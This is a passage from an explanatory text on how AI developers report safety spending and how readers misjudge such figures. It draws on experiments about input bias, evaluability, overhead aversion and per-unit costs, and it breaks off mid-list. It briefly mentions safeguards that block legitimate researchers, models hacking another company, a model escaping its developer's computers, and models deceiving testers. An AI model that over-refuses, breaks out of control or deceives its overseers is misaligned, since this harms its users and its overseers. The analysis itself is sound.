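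Anthropic does include some unflattering information. According to the passage that Davis quotes, its safeguards against misuse still block many legitimate researchers. Researchers can apply for verified access, but the review can take days or weeks, and some plans and platforms don't offer the programme. This admission is useful because paying customers learn that the product may refuse to do their work. It is also one of the easiest for a safety-minded company to make, because it suggests the company is too careful. Anthropic's statement that its models may significantly help attackers is more damaging to the company, and therefore more credible.

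Anthropic also routinely publishes some counts that are against its interest. It reports how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Successful appeals are bans that Anthropic itself decided to reverse, and a company interested only in its image would have left them out. The number of bans is harder to interpret, because it could rise if Anthropic got better at catching misuse or if there was more misuse.

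### Telling deception, selection and simplification apart

A company can mislead readers by reporting a false figure, choosing a flattering figure from several true ones, or simplifying in good faith. The invented company from the first chapter can truthfully report a safety share of 4%, 6% or 15%. If it announced 25%, knowing that none of its records supported the number, it would be deceiving its readers. If it calculated all three shares and published the 15% because it was the highest, it would be selecting. If it published the 6%, said that this was a share of research compute and left the details to an appendix, it would be simplifying, and anyone who read the appendix would have no reason to feel misled.

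For a company that sells shares, selective reporting can come close to deception. Merkl-Davies and Brennan mention a US securities rule that prohibits leaving out material facts if the omission makes a statement misleading.

Researchers don't agree on how much of this behaviour is deliberate. When Merkl-Davies and Brennan wrote, American researchers tended to assume that managers disclose more to inform investors, while researchers elsewhere tended to assume they do it to manage impressions. Only eight studies had effectively tested one explanation against the other. Two other studies looked for intent by checking whether managers presented results favourably and then sold their own shares before bad news could lower the price, and both found evidence that they did.

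The same check would reveal little about Anthropic. Amodei posted her foreword on 21 October 2026, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) five days later. Anthropic may have timed the report to impress investors. But the share sale was widely expected, and a company that wanted to inform investors honestly would also have published it before they had to decide.

The direction of companies' forecasting errors is better evidence, because if the errors are honest, some companies should spend more than they expected and others less. US securities rules require companies to estimate their coming capital spending on pollution controls if the amounts are material, so researchers can compare the estimates with what the companies later spent. A 2005 study by Dennis Patten, one of Cho's co-authors, found that actual spending was generally well below the projections. *The Psychological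 Influences Driving Management’s Disclosure of Overstated Environmental Projections* also describes earlier research as showing that managers often overstate these projections significantly.

*Does managerial ability affect the quality of environmental financial disclosure?* (2019) found that more able managers made smaller errors in projecting environmental spending, so skill explains part of the problem. But companies projected their total capital spending fairly accurately, so general incompetence probably doesn't explain the rest. The cause could still be innocent, since pollution projects may face more delays than other building work. To rule that out, a researcher would have to compare pollution projects with others that need similar permits.

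AI developers have published too few projections of safety spending to test whether shortfalls outnumber overruns. OpenAI's 20% pledge is a single case. If developers published their planned safety compute for the year each January, and the total they had used each December, a few years of figures would show which was more common.

Selection is harder to detect, because every published fact may be true. When Calvin listed Anthropic's worst conduct, including its enormous compute deals and its weakened commitment to pause, Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included the delay of a powerful model and strict filters on biology. Thezvi accepts that the items on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices from Anthropic. Either list alone would mislead readers, and they got both only because a critic had compiled the first.

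A company's critics won't always know what it left out, but one sign of selective reporting is that the company stops publishing a figure once it becomes unflattering. The case that Anthropic reports selectively would be much weaker if it again measured the share of its spending that goes to safety and published a fall from 6% to 4% by the same method. Switching to headcount in the year the share fell would strengthen the case, although a company can have good reasons to change its measures.

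Deception usually comes to light through internal records or the people who have seen them. Haugen's documents, for example, showed that Facebook had much more detailed figures on at least some of the work behind its totals of $13 billion and 40,000 people, but chose to publish the totals. This is evidence of selection, though the documents didn't show that the totals were false. Publishing only the totals would be honest simplification if the breakdown by country wouldn't have changed what readers thought of them, but it surely would have for a reader outside the United States.

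## How readers infer results from spending

A company gains by publishing a flattering spending figure only if readers take higher spending as a sign of better results. Experiments suggest that people often do, even when they accept that the amount spent shouldn't affect their judgement. Most of these experiments used ordinary things such as student presentations, fudge and paintings, so the findings may not fully apply to AI companies' budgets.

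### The input bias

*The input bias* (Chinander and Schweitzer, 2003) defines the bias as judging a result to be better because more went into it, when the amount of input is not evidence of the result's quality. In the first of the paper's four experiments, 83 people watched recordings of two student presentations, one on electronic ink and one on optical switches. Before each recording, they read how long the speaker had spent preparing. One group read that the first speaker had spent 8 hours and 34 minutes and the second 37 minutes, while the other group read the reverse. Both groups watched the same recordings and rated them from 1 to 10 on five aspects, including organisation and the speaker's knowledge. People rated both presentations higher when they believed the speaker had prepared for longer.

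In the second experiment, 60 people tasted two kinds of fudge. The researchers told them that the ingredients were similar but that one kind was made with very expensive machinery and the other with inexpensive machinery. People tended to prefer whichever fudge was supposedly made with the expensive machinery.

Expecting a well-prepared talk may lead people to notice its good points while they watch, but this can't fully explain the gap in ratings. When the researchers showed 63 students the electronic ink presentation and told them the preparation time only afterwards, the gap was slightly larger than before. Chinander and Schweitzer think people automatically associate high inputs with good results because the two often go together.

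In the fourth experiment, 160 people compared a raspberry iced tea with a lemon one. Half got sweetened tea, and half got tea that the researchers had spoiled with salt and lime juice.

| What people rated | People | Average rating with high input | Average rating with low input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic ink talk (1–10) | 83 | 7.11 | 5.86 |
| Optical switches talk (1–10) | same 83 | 7.38 | 6.62 |
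| Fudge B compared with fudge A (1–7) | 60 | 5.00 | 3.43 |
| Electronic ink talk, input given afterwards (1–10) | 63 | 7.65 | 6.21 |
| Sweetened raspberry tea compared with lemon (1–7) | 80 | 4.60 | 3.48 |
| Spoiled raspberry tea compared with lemon (1–7) | 80 | 4.28 | 4.68 |

The gaps range from about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary) to a full one, except for the spoiled tea, where the difference was not statistically significant. That is a large effect, given that 65% to 83% of participants, depending on the experiment, said the input should not influence their ratings. The effect mostly persisted among those participants.

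The effect also persisted in the later experiments among people who said the input had not influenced them. In the first experiment, the differences for this group were not statistically significant. Another weakness of the first experiment is that preparation time is a reasonable clue to a speaker's knowledge, one of the five aspects. The fudge experiment is a better test because people could judge the taste for themselves, though some may have guessed that the researchers mentioned the machinery because they expected it to matter.

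Chinander and Schweitzer suggest that the spoiled tea was an exception because a bad experience makes people think more carefully. If so, readers who have just learned that a developer's models broke into another company's systems may give the developer no credit for its safety budget. But the participants compared two equally bad teas, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who tasted only one would have judged it less harshly if it came from an expensive machine.

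In an ordinary year, a developer has neither a public disaster nor clear proof of success. Chinander and Schweitzer expect the bias to be strongest in situations like this, where results are hard to evaluate and inputs are prominent and easy to measure.

A 1996 study by Baron and Maxwell found that information about cost influenced how much people would pay for services such as crime prevention, even when they believed the cost was unrelated to the benefits. In crime prevention, as in AI safety, success consists of events that don't happen. Someone who hears that a safety programme costs $500 million instead of $50 million may consider it more worthwhile without learning anything about what it does.

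An irrelevant figure can also draw attention away from a relevant one. In experiments that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published in 1981, people predicting a student's university grades relied less on the student's school grades when they also received useless facts, such as how many plants the student owned. Readers could similarly give less weight to a model's test results when a safety budget is printed next to them. Bastardi and Shafir found in 1998 that people often delayed a decision to wait for irrelevant information, then used it to decide. Journalists and campaigners who have spent months asking a company for its safety budget may give the number too much weight when they get it.

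### The effort heuristic and its replications

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) proposed in *The Effort Heuristic* that people use the effort behind a work as a rule of thumb for its quality. They told some readers of a poem that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18. Those who heard 18 hours rated it more favourably and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, people judged two paintings by the same artist and tended to prefer whichever one they were told had taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on effort as much as everyone else did.

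The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. People rated one piece higher if they were told that the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was greater when the picture was blurred. Most readers of AI news have only unclear information about how safe a model is, so they probably rely more on effort to judge it than someone who can examine the test results.

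FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat these experiments, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They reproduced the result for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment with different participants gave mixed results. One possible reason for the difference is that people who judged the paintings saw both 4 hours and 26 hours, while each reader of the poem saw only one number and may not have known whether it was a lot. This can't fully explain the difference, because Chinander and Schweitzer's students also saw only one preparation time and it affected their ratings considerably.

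The effect also depends on what people believe produces good work. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) reports two experiments that prompted people to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, by stating one of these theories outright or by changing whether people first judged the work's quality or the artist's talent. Whether people took high effort as a sign of high quality depended on which theory they had in mind. *Do Costly Options Lead to Better Outcomes?* (Cheng, Mukhopadhyay and Schrift, 2017) links a similar inference to the Protestant work ethic, so it may vary between people as well as between situations.

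People reading about AI safety may apply either theory. Readers who think safety is mostly a matter of thorough testing will be impressed by a large budget, while those who think it depends on one or two scientific breakthroughs will care more about who works at the company. Effort may even count against a work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call this an "effort-derogation effect", which they found in judgements of twenty drawings from a test of everyday, rather than professional, creativity.

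People also overrate the results of their own effort. In one experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan under conditions that demanded either high or low effort. The high-effort group rated their own slogans at 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 in the low-effort group. But 24 independent judges gave the two sets of slogans almost the same scores, 2.54 and 2.48. The sample was small, and the difference between the writers' ratings only just reached statistical significance. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a company's own assessment of its safety work, because the staff who write it know how hard the work was and could sincerely overrate what it achieved.

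### Showing the work

Companies can also influence readers by showing them effort. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) describe five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, some of which signalled that they were working while the customer waited. People sometimes preferred waiting for these sites to getting the same results instantly.

*Lifting the Veil* studies what happens when a company discloses the variable costs of making a product. According to the paper, people like to see a company's operations because they become more aware of the effort involved and feel grateful, and they are then willing to pay more. This differs from the input bias because customers can feel grateful without believing that the product is any better.

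A developer can display its safety work in much the same way. Anthropic reported that its monitors had checked more than a billion of its agents' decisions in August 2026. Few readers can tell whether a billion checks are enough, but the number makes it easy to picture a system constantly at work. It would give the same impression of diligence even if the monitors missed most of the dangerous actions.

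Other experiments, on paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising, suggest that people treat effort as a sign of good character and reward it even when it produces nothing extra. This inference is easier to defend than the input bias when applied to safety spending, because devoting scarce chips to safety work is some evidence of a developer's priorities. However, a developer that cares a great deal about safety can still release a dangerous model.

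### A figure with nothing to compare it with

If a developer announces only that it spent $500 million on safety last year, few readers will know whether that is a lot for such a company. The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed the evaluability hypothesis in 1996, which says that people give little weight to a quality they find hard to judge on its own, even if it is important, and rely on whatever is easy to judge.

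His best-known example involves two second-hand music dictionaries. One has 10,000 entries and is like new, and the other has 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in good condition. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Anyone can judge a torn cover, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number meant little to them until they could compare it with another.

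If readers treat the $500 million like the number of dictionary entries, they will mostly ignore it and judge the company by something easier to evaluate, such as a recent hacking incident or how often its chatbot refuses their requests. But unlike dictionary entries, money is something people can compare with their own income. Half a billion dollars is enormous by that standard, and its size alone will impress some readers. The hypothesis doesn't predict which reaction is more common.

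Readers can judge a percentage against a known maximum of 100, which a dollar amount lacks. The invented company from the first chapter devotes $300 million of its research compute, or 6%, to safety. This may seem generous to readers who see only the dollar amount and stingy to those who see only the percentage.

A rival's figure makes the $500 million much easier to judge. Suppose two invented developers publish their safety budgets on the same day.

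| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $500m | $200m |
| All costs | $25bn | $4bn |
| Safety share | 2% | 5% |

If a newspaper prints only the first row, A appears two and a half times as committed to safety as B. Printing only the last row reverses the ratio. Comparing the figures makes each one easier to judge but no more relevant to whether the models are safe. It may even make matters worse, because readers who would have ignored a lone figure now have a simple ranking. Psychologists call it "attribute substitution" when people answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. Here, readers would be judging which company spends more instead of whose models are less likely to cause harm.

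A company that chooses its own comparison strongly influences the result. Developer A would rather be compared with B than with a developer that spends $1 billion. Facebook chose its own comparison when it claimed to outspend its rivals on safety.

### When spending counts against a company

Some readers draw the opposite conclusion, that a company which spends heavily on a social good must have neglected its product. *When Going Green Backfires* (Newman, Gorlin and Dhar, 2014) compared people's interest in products when the company had set out to make them better for the environment and when the same benefit was an unintended side effect. People were less likely to want the product when the benefit was intended, because they assumed the company had diverted resources from quality. The researchers found similar reactions to other supposed tradeoffs, such as between health and taste in food.

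Customers might have the same suspicion about an AI company that advertises a large safety budget. They may expect its model to refuse too often, run slowly or write worse code than a rival's. A developer might therefore sell more by describing a safety improvement as a by-product of better engineering, even if it did the work for safety's sake. Customers would then underestimate how much it spends on safety.

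Customers who suspect a tradeoff between safety and quality in AI are sometimes right. Anthropic's safeguards block many legitimate researchers, and OpenAI's monitoring takes extra compute. In other cases, such as training a model to follow instructions, safety and quality can improve together.

High spending can also suggest waste. If two developers' models perform equally well on the same safety tests but one developer spent five times as much, the obvious conclusion is that it was less efficient. Someone with an input bias would instead prefer the developer that spent more. But readers can't notice waste unless they know the results, and they don't know the results for most safety budgets.

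### How investors react

Investors have more reason than other readers to object to spending that earns nothing. *Managers' green investment disclosures and investors' reaction* (Martin and Moser, 2016) reports a study of how investors respond to such spending in experimental markets, where participants played managers and investors and traded for real money. The managers could disclose that they had made a green investment, which benefited society but did not increase the company's future cash flows.

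Potential investors still responded favourably to these disclosures, and more so when managers emphasised the benefits to society than when they emphasised the cost to the company. Managers seemed to anticipate this, since they tended to disclose their investments and stress the benefits.

Investors in this experiment could not have been hoping for higher profits, the most obvious reason to welcome green spending outside the laboratory, where they might expect it to prevent fines or attract customers. At least some of them must therefore have valued the social benefit itself or felt better about a company that provided it. This differs from the input bias, because an investor who knowingly pays a little more for a company that does good has made no mistake.

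The result suggests that an AI developer would please investors more by describing what its safety work achieved than by reporting what it cost. This may be one reason Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* gives many examples and few costs. The comparison is loose, because safety spending can affect a developer's profits. A fund considering a multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic will also examine those effects more closely than an experiment participant with a few dollars at stake.

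### When it is reasonable to infer results from spending

Judging results by spending is often sensible. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, calls effort a generally reliable indicator of quality, since paintings and books that take longer usually turn out better. Chinander and Schweitzer accept inputs as a substitute for results when the relationship between them is "direct, consistent, and unbiased". They give examples of how each condition can fail. Longer hospital stays aren't always better for patients, because they raise the risk of infection. Companies differ in efficiency and in how they account for research, and an employee can stay late just to look busy.

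A simple calculation shows how much a safety budget should change a reader's mind. Suppose that half of all developers have safety programmes that work, meaning the programmes greatly reduce the risk from their developers' models. Suppose that 60% of these developers spend heavily on safety, compared with 30% of the rest. Suppose also that 90% of the working programmes pass an independent test, but only 10% of the others do.

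| What the reader learns about a developer | Chance that its programme works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| It spends heavily | 67% |
| It reports heavy spending, but half of the low spenders relabel other work as safety | 55% |
| It passed the test | 90% |
| It passed the test and spends heavily | 95% |
| It failed the test but spends heavily | 18% |

The second row follows because heavy spending is twice as common among developers whose programmes work as among those whose programmes do not. Two out of every three heavy spenders therefore have working programmes, so a reader with no other information is right to be somewhat reassured.

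The third row assumes that spending is easy to fake and that half of the low spenders in each group relabel enough work to report a high figure. In that case, 80% of the developers with working programmes and 65% of the others will appear to spend heavily. Readers can then learn very little from the reported figure, even about developers that report honestly. Chips set aside for safety under an outside audit would be harder to fake than a total that depends on how a company classifies mixed-purpose work.

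Once the test result is available, spending hardly matters. It raises the chance that the programme works from 90% to 95% for a developer that passed, and a developer that failed probably has a programme that doesn't work, however much it spends. The last two rows assume that, among programmes of the same kind, spending doesn't affect the chance of passing. If a company can use its budget to train models specifically for the test, a pass is weaker evidence. Current safety tests are far less reliable than this invented one, partly because some scores rise with general capability, so a reasonable reader would give spending more weight than the table suggests. Readers show input bias if they keep giving spending that weight when they have much better evidence.

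The calculation also assumes that every developer's models would be equally dangerous without safety work, but a company may spend more because its models are more dangerous. Suppose one developer's weak model would cause 2 serious incidents a year without safety work, and the developer spends $20 million and prevents 1 of them. A second developer's powerful model would cause 40, and that developer spends $500 million and prevents 30. The second developer spends 25 times as much and prevents a larger share of the incidents, but its model still causes 10 a year, compared with 1 for the first. A reader who chose the higher spender for safety would choose the more dangerous model.

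Medical researchers call a similar problem confounding by indication. The sickest patients tend to get the strongest drugs, so a drug that helps can appear to do harm. Changes in safety spending over time can mislead readers in the same way. OpenAI's shift of computing power to safety work after the Hugging Face attack may have made its models safer than they would otherwise have been. But the shift was also a response to evidence that the models were more dangerous than OpenAI had thought, so readers who see only the increase may be wrongly reassured.

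### From fudge to AI safety budgets

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI company from its safety budget, so any claim about how people would do so rests on analogy. There are still good reasons to expect an input bias. In Chinander and Schweitzer's experiments, the input influenced people even though they could taste the tea or watch the talk. Someone reading about a safety budget cannot experience the result directly, and the experiment with the blurred armour suggests that uncertainty increases the influence of effort. The results of safety work are also probably harder to judge than anything in these experiments.

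The main reason for doubt is that a safety budget comes from a company that wants to look good. The researchers presented preparation times and machinery as plain facts, and participants had little cause to question them. Readers who distrust AI companies may dismiss the number or take it as a sign that the company has something to hide. Visible effort pleased customers in Buell and Norton's experiments even though the website itself displayed it, but a travel site does little harm by exaggerating how hard it is searching.

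The unit in which a company reports its spending may also affect how much effort readers infer. Most people can grasp eight hours of preparation more easily than a million GPU-hours. The review of AI-made art raises the possibility that people assume by default that AI systems work quickly. If they do, a large amount of compute may seem like less effort than a hundred researchers working for a year, even when AI agents use the compute to do the same research. A company could then impress the public more by reporting its headcount than its compute share, regardless of which contributed more to safety.

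Regulators and professional investors may be less prone to the bias, because they can ask for test results and compare several companies. But people with expertise still showed the bias when they judged the paintings. Chinander and Schweitzer also suspect that having to justify a judgement can make people rely more on inputs, because they look for something objective to cite. An official who must defend a decision in writing may find it easier to cite a budget of $500 million than ambiguous test results.

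Warning readers about the bias probably won't help much, because most participants already agreed that the input should not matter. Chinander and Schweitzer recommend that, for important decisions, people judge results without knowing what went into them. The Future of Life Institute's graders nearly do this, but mainly because companies publish so little about their spending.

Researchers could run an inexpensive experiment to test directly whether readers infer safety from spending. They could give several thousand people the same description of an AI model and its safety test results, then randomly tell them that the developer had spent $50 million on safety, that it had spent $500 million, or nothing about spending. Each person would estimate the chance that the model causes serious harm in the next year. If the $500 million group gave lower estimates than the $50 million group, that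 would be evidence that readers do infer safety from spending. Some groups could also see a rival's budget, a report of a recent incident, or a statement that an independent auditor had checked the figure. The audit statement would show whether distrust of the company cancels the bias and whether an audit restores it. An audit can confirm that a developer spent the $500 million, but readers could easily take that as confirmation that the spending made the model safer.

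## Cost per result, ratios and other per-unit figures

A per-unit figure divides a cost by a count of results, as in dollars per incident prevented, so it seems to show both what a developer spent on safety and what the money achieved. It also turns very large totals into numbers people can picture. But it is easy to misread, and in AI safety the count of results is often a guess.

### Large totals and smaller units

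Many people have trouble telling one large sum from another. When American adults placed large numbers on a line, about half spaced them correctly, but nearly all the others put one million roughly halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. *Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019) reports an experiment in which people supported a government spending bill about equally whether its total cost was given as $718 billion or $718 million.

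*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) tested whether smaller units make people more sensitive to differences in amount. In March 2020, 392 people rated, from 0 to 100, how well a US relief package would address the economic impact of COVID-19. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment of either $1,200 or $24,000 per person. In both cases, the larger amount was twenty times the smaller one. It raised ratings by about 35 points for individual payments but only about 10 for national packages. The national package paid for much more than cash payments, so the result could partly reflect what people thought the money was for.

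Two further experiments avoided this problem. About 400 people in each saw the costs of eight government programmes, then ranked them from memory and were paid for accuracy. Those who saw national totals put about 18 of the 28 pairs in the right order, compared with 14 expected from random guessing. Those who saw the cost per head of population got 19.2 right. Costs in "capitol domes", an unfamiliar unit that the researchers set at $20 million, worked about as well, with 19.9 right, so the benefit came from smaller numbers and not from a familiar unit. The benefit was also modest in a fourth experiment, where people chose the cheaper of two programmes 69% of the time when they saw costs per head and 63% when they saw totals.

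All of these conversions divided every programme's cost by the same number, so the ratios between programmes stayed the same. A safety budget per user is different because developers have different numbers of users. Suppose one developer spends $500 million on safety and has 250 million users, while another spends $200 million and has 20 million users. The first spends $2 per user and the second $10. Dividing both budgets by the US population would still give the first developer the larger figure, but dividing by users reverses the order. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the danger grows with the number of users. It probably does for fraud, but much less for a model that could escape from the company's own computers.

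### Why a smaller saving can prevent more incidents

Americans measure a car's fuel efficiency in miles per gallon. Replacing a car that gets 18 miles per gallon with one that gets 28 saves 198 gallons over 10,000 miles. Going from 34 to 50 saves only 94 gallons, although it looks like the bigger improvement. In an experiment published in 2008, 77 college students tried to rank five such replacements by how much fuel they would save. Sixty per cent ranked them by the increase in miles per gallon, and only 1% put them in the correct order.

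Adding gallons per 100 miles removed much of the confusion. The same researchers asked 171 adults to choose which half of a town's 200 cars to replace. One plan replaced the 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with cars that got 19. The other replaced the 100 that got 34 with cars that got 44. The first plan would save more than twice as much fuel, but 25% of people chose it when they saw miles per gallon alone, compared with 64% when they also saw gallons per 100 miles.

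The cost per incident prevented can mislead readers in a similar way. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend.

| Cost per incident prevented | Incidents prevented with $100 million | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10 | |
| $5m | 20 | 10 |
| $2.5m | 40 | 20 |

The first improvement cuts the cost per incident prevented by $5 million and the second by only $2.5 million, but the second prevents twice as many additional incidents for the same spending. A reader who compares the savings would prefer the wrong one. Reporting incidents prevented per $100 million avoids this mistake, because the figures are then 10, 20 and 40, and readers can subtract them to see how many more incidents each improvement prevents.

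Cost per result is still a useful unit when the number of results needed is fixed. If a company has to repair ten known faults, and the cost of each repair falls from $10 million to $5 million and then to $2.5 million, the first drop saves it $50 million and the second saves $25 million. Companies should divide by whatever is fixed, so one with a fixed budget should report results per dollar, and one with a fixed list of jobs should report dollars per job.

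Averaging per-unit costs is misleading for the same reason. If one team spends $50 million at $10 million per incident prevented, and another spends $50 million at $2.5 million, together they prevent 25 incidents at an overall cost of $4 million per incident. The average of the two teams' per-incident costs is $6.25 million, about 56% higher.

### Average and marginal cost

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 million and prevents 50 incidents, an average of $2 million per incident prevented. If the last $20 million prevented only 2 of them, the marginal cost, meaning the cost of preventing one more incident, is about $10 million. A donor who relied on the average would expect another $20 million to prevent 10 incidents, when a better estimate is 2, or fewer if the company has already done the easiest work.

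A donor therefore needs the marginal cost, which can also be lower than the average. If a company has spent $50 million on a monitoring system that prevents 25 incidents, it has spent $2 million per incident prevented. If extending the system to another product costs $2 million and prevents 10 more, each of those costs $200,000 to prevent, a tenth as much.

The average is still useful for judging a whole programme. If each incident would have caused $5 million of damage, preventing 50 of them avoided $250 million of damage, and the company was right to run the programme. But the last $20 million of spending prevented only $10 million of damage. An investor could reasonably support the programme as a whole and oppose its latest expansion.

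Companies rarely know their marginal cost precisely, because nobody can identify which spending was the last $20 million. Managers could name the projects they would have dropped with a smaller budget and estimate what those projects prevented. But a donor also has to consider whether the company would have paid for the work anyway. If so, the gift only frees the company's own money, and its effect is whatever the company does with that money, which may be to train a stronger model.

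### Overhead and results in charity experiments

Donors often judge charities by the overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to administration and fundraising. *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) argues that donors interested in efficiency should compare the price of what charities produce. If donors don't know the price, it advises them to look at changes in overhead instead of its level.

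The researchers first asked 449 students which of two charities should receive $100, then carried out one of the choices, picked at random. One charity encouraged young people to volunteer and had no overhead on the donation. The other supplied clean water in developing countries. When the water charity also had no overhead, 73% chose it. When it had 50% overhead, 49% did. When students were told that someone else had already paid that overhead, 71% did. The students seem to have wanted their own money to reach the cause. If they had taken high overhead as a sign of a badly run charity, it should have put them off no matter who paid for it.

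The students who switched were being partly reasonable, since the water charity received only $50 in the group with unpaid overhead. That explanation fits the field experiment that followed less well. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 potential donors about projects costing $20,000 each, and told three-quarters of them that a private donor had given $10,000.

| What the letter said about the $10,000 | Donors (of 10,000) | Raised |
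|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 336 | $8,040 |
| It was a first contribution | 475 | $13,220 |
| It would match other people's gifts | 441 | $12,210 |
| It paid the campaign's overhead | 855 | $23,120 |

Using the gift to cover overhead raised 75% more than announcing it as a first contribution, although a charity can spend the combined money the same way in either case. Gneezy and colleagues propose this as a fundraising method, and it also shows how easily a charity can change what donors think their money pays for without changing what it does.

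In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give to two invented charities, one with better results and the other with lower overhead. The first spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved 5 lives with the rest. The second saved less than half as many lives. People who saw only one charity offered an average of $156 if it was the first and $254 if it was the second. People who saw both offered an average of $310 to the first and $102 to the second. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this reversal, as it did for the music dictionaries.

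In a second study, with 201 people, Caviola and colleagues varied the overhead of the more effective charity.

| Invented charity | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer beside the last charity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% overhead, 5 lives | $284 | $358 (against $60) |
| 30% overhead, 5 lives | $192 | $294 (against $143) |
| 90% overhead, 5 lives | $117 | $241 (against $161) |
| 5% overhead, 2 lives | $316 | |

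People who saw only one charity offered no more when it saved 5 lives than when it saved 2 at the same overhead. When people saw two charities side by side, high overhead still narrowed the more effective charity's lead, and at 90% overhead the lead was no longer statistically significant. So a comparison helps people notice results, but many still dislike overhead itself.

*Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022), a replication with 250 people in Britain, found the same reversal for charities that save human lives and a weaker one for charities that save animals. In the human version, people who saw only one charity offered £79 if it had low overhead and £65 if it was the more effective one. This gap was smaller than in the original study and only just statistically significant. The choices were again mostly hypothetical, though Spiteri gave 5% of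 the amounts to real charities.

*The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2017) tested adding scientific evidence of a charity's impact to fundraising letters that told one beneficiary's story. On average, the evidence changed neither the likelihood of giving nor the size of gifts. But previous large donors became more likely to give and gave more, while previous small donors became less likely to give. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors want to help as much as possible and small donors give for the good feeling. Foundations that fund AI safety research are probably more like the large donors, so evidence of results may well influence them.

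Overhead aversion could still distort what they pay for. A safety research group may need engineers to keep its chips running and lawyers to negotiate access to a company's models. If it counts these staff as administration, it will look wasteful next to a group that does without them and learns less. How overhead is presented also matters. In an experiment by Geiser and Lewis (2021), organisations seemed more efficient when people saw donations per dollar of overhead instead of overhead per dollar donated, even though five dollars donated per dollar of overhead is the same as twenty cents of overhead per dollar donated.

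### A percentage of what?

Companies that promise part of a sale to charity can state the amount in several ways. Kleber, Florack and Chladek (2016) cite an analysis of US campaigns in 2010, in which 35% gave a dollar amount, 25% a percentage of the price and 20% a percentage of the profit. Olsen, Pracejus and Brown reported in 2003 that people almost always overestimate donations stated as a percentage of profit. Some treat profit as if it were the price, and many also think profits are much higher than they are. If a company makes $5 of profit on a $50 product and promises 10% of that profit, the charity gets 50 cents, but someone who takes 10% of the price expects it to get $5.

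The gap could be far wider at an AI developer. Anthropic made a loss in 2025, so a pledge of 10% of its profit would have produced nothing for safety. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's revenue, a pledge of 10% of revenue would have produced $450 million. Bloomberg made a similar mistake about which total Anthropic's 6% was a share of.

Customers may give little attention to the percentage of a sale that goes to charity. INFORMS's *When firms and customers share charitable responsibility profits rise but donations fall*, a summary of an experiment on such sales, reports that buyers felt about equally good whether 1% or 99% of their payment went to charity. A firm can therefore gain most of the benefit with a tiny contribution. But in five other studies, consumers preferred a brand that gave a higher share of its profits over one that gave more dollars, because they took the share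 as a sign of generosity. The results may differ because people ignore the size of a percentage unless they have another to compare it with. If readers treat safety spending this way, a developer whose rivals publish nothing has little reason to announce more than a token share.

### Dollars per researcher and per capability dollar

It helps to check whether anyone has observed the denominator of a per-unit figure about AI safety. Dollars per safety researcher passes this test if the company says whom it counts. The invented company from the first chapter spends $390 million on salaries and compute for 150 safety researchers, or $2.6 million each, compared with $6.1 million for each capability researcher. The figure can help a donor or a job applicant judge whether safety staff have enough compute.

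Spending per researcher does not measure results, and it can rise for bad reasons. If the company dismissed 50 of its safety researchers and gave their compute to those who remained, the figure would rise to $3.6 million.

Donors who pay to train new researchers use the figure differently, as a cost per result. Suppose a $5 million training programme has 100 participants, 20 of whom go on to work in AI safety. It costs $50,000 per participant and $250,000 per researcher, and anyone can check both figures. But if 15 of the 20 would have found such work without the programme, it added only 5 researchers, at $1 million each. The donor most needs this last figure, but it can only be estimated because it depends on what participants would have done otherwise.

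In the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, both amounts are observable, but reclassifying mixed-purpose work from one to the other changes both at once. The invented company spends 7.5 cents on safety research for each dollar of capability research. It could also describe the same spending as about $13 on capability research for every safety dollar, which sounds much worse.

Nobody has measured how much danger from capability work a safety dollar cancels out, though readers may infer from the ratio that it is a fixed amount. The ratio also rises when a company cuts capability research. If the invented company halved its spending on that research, the ratio would double to 15 cents without any additional safety work. This may be an improvement, since slower capability work gives the company's safety researchers more time to keep up, but a reader would wrongly assume that the company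 had expanded its safety research.

Dollars per incident prevented has the weakest denominator of these, because prevented incidents can't be observed. Suppose a company spends an extra $50 million and its incidents fall from 40 to 30. That works out to $5 million per incident prevented if incidents would otherwise have stayed at 40. If growing use of its models would have raised them to 60, the spending prevented 30, at about $1.7 million each. If they would have fallen to 32 anyway, it prevented 2, at $25 million each.

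### The price of a hundredth of a percentage point

Some donors want to compare safety projects by how much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe. One unit used on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with limited money, is dollars per 0.01 percentage point of catastrophic risk averted. A project that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.99% would avert 0.01 percentage point.

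Nobody can observe this denominator, so an estimate has to combine several guesses. Suppose a $10 million project aims to stop models from deceiving the people who test them, and a donor makes these guesses:

- AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Deception of this kind accounts for 20% of that risk.
- The project has a 10% chance of finding a method that works.
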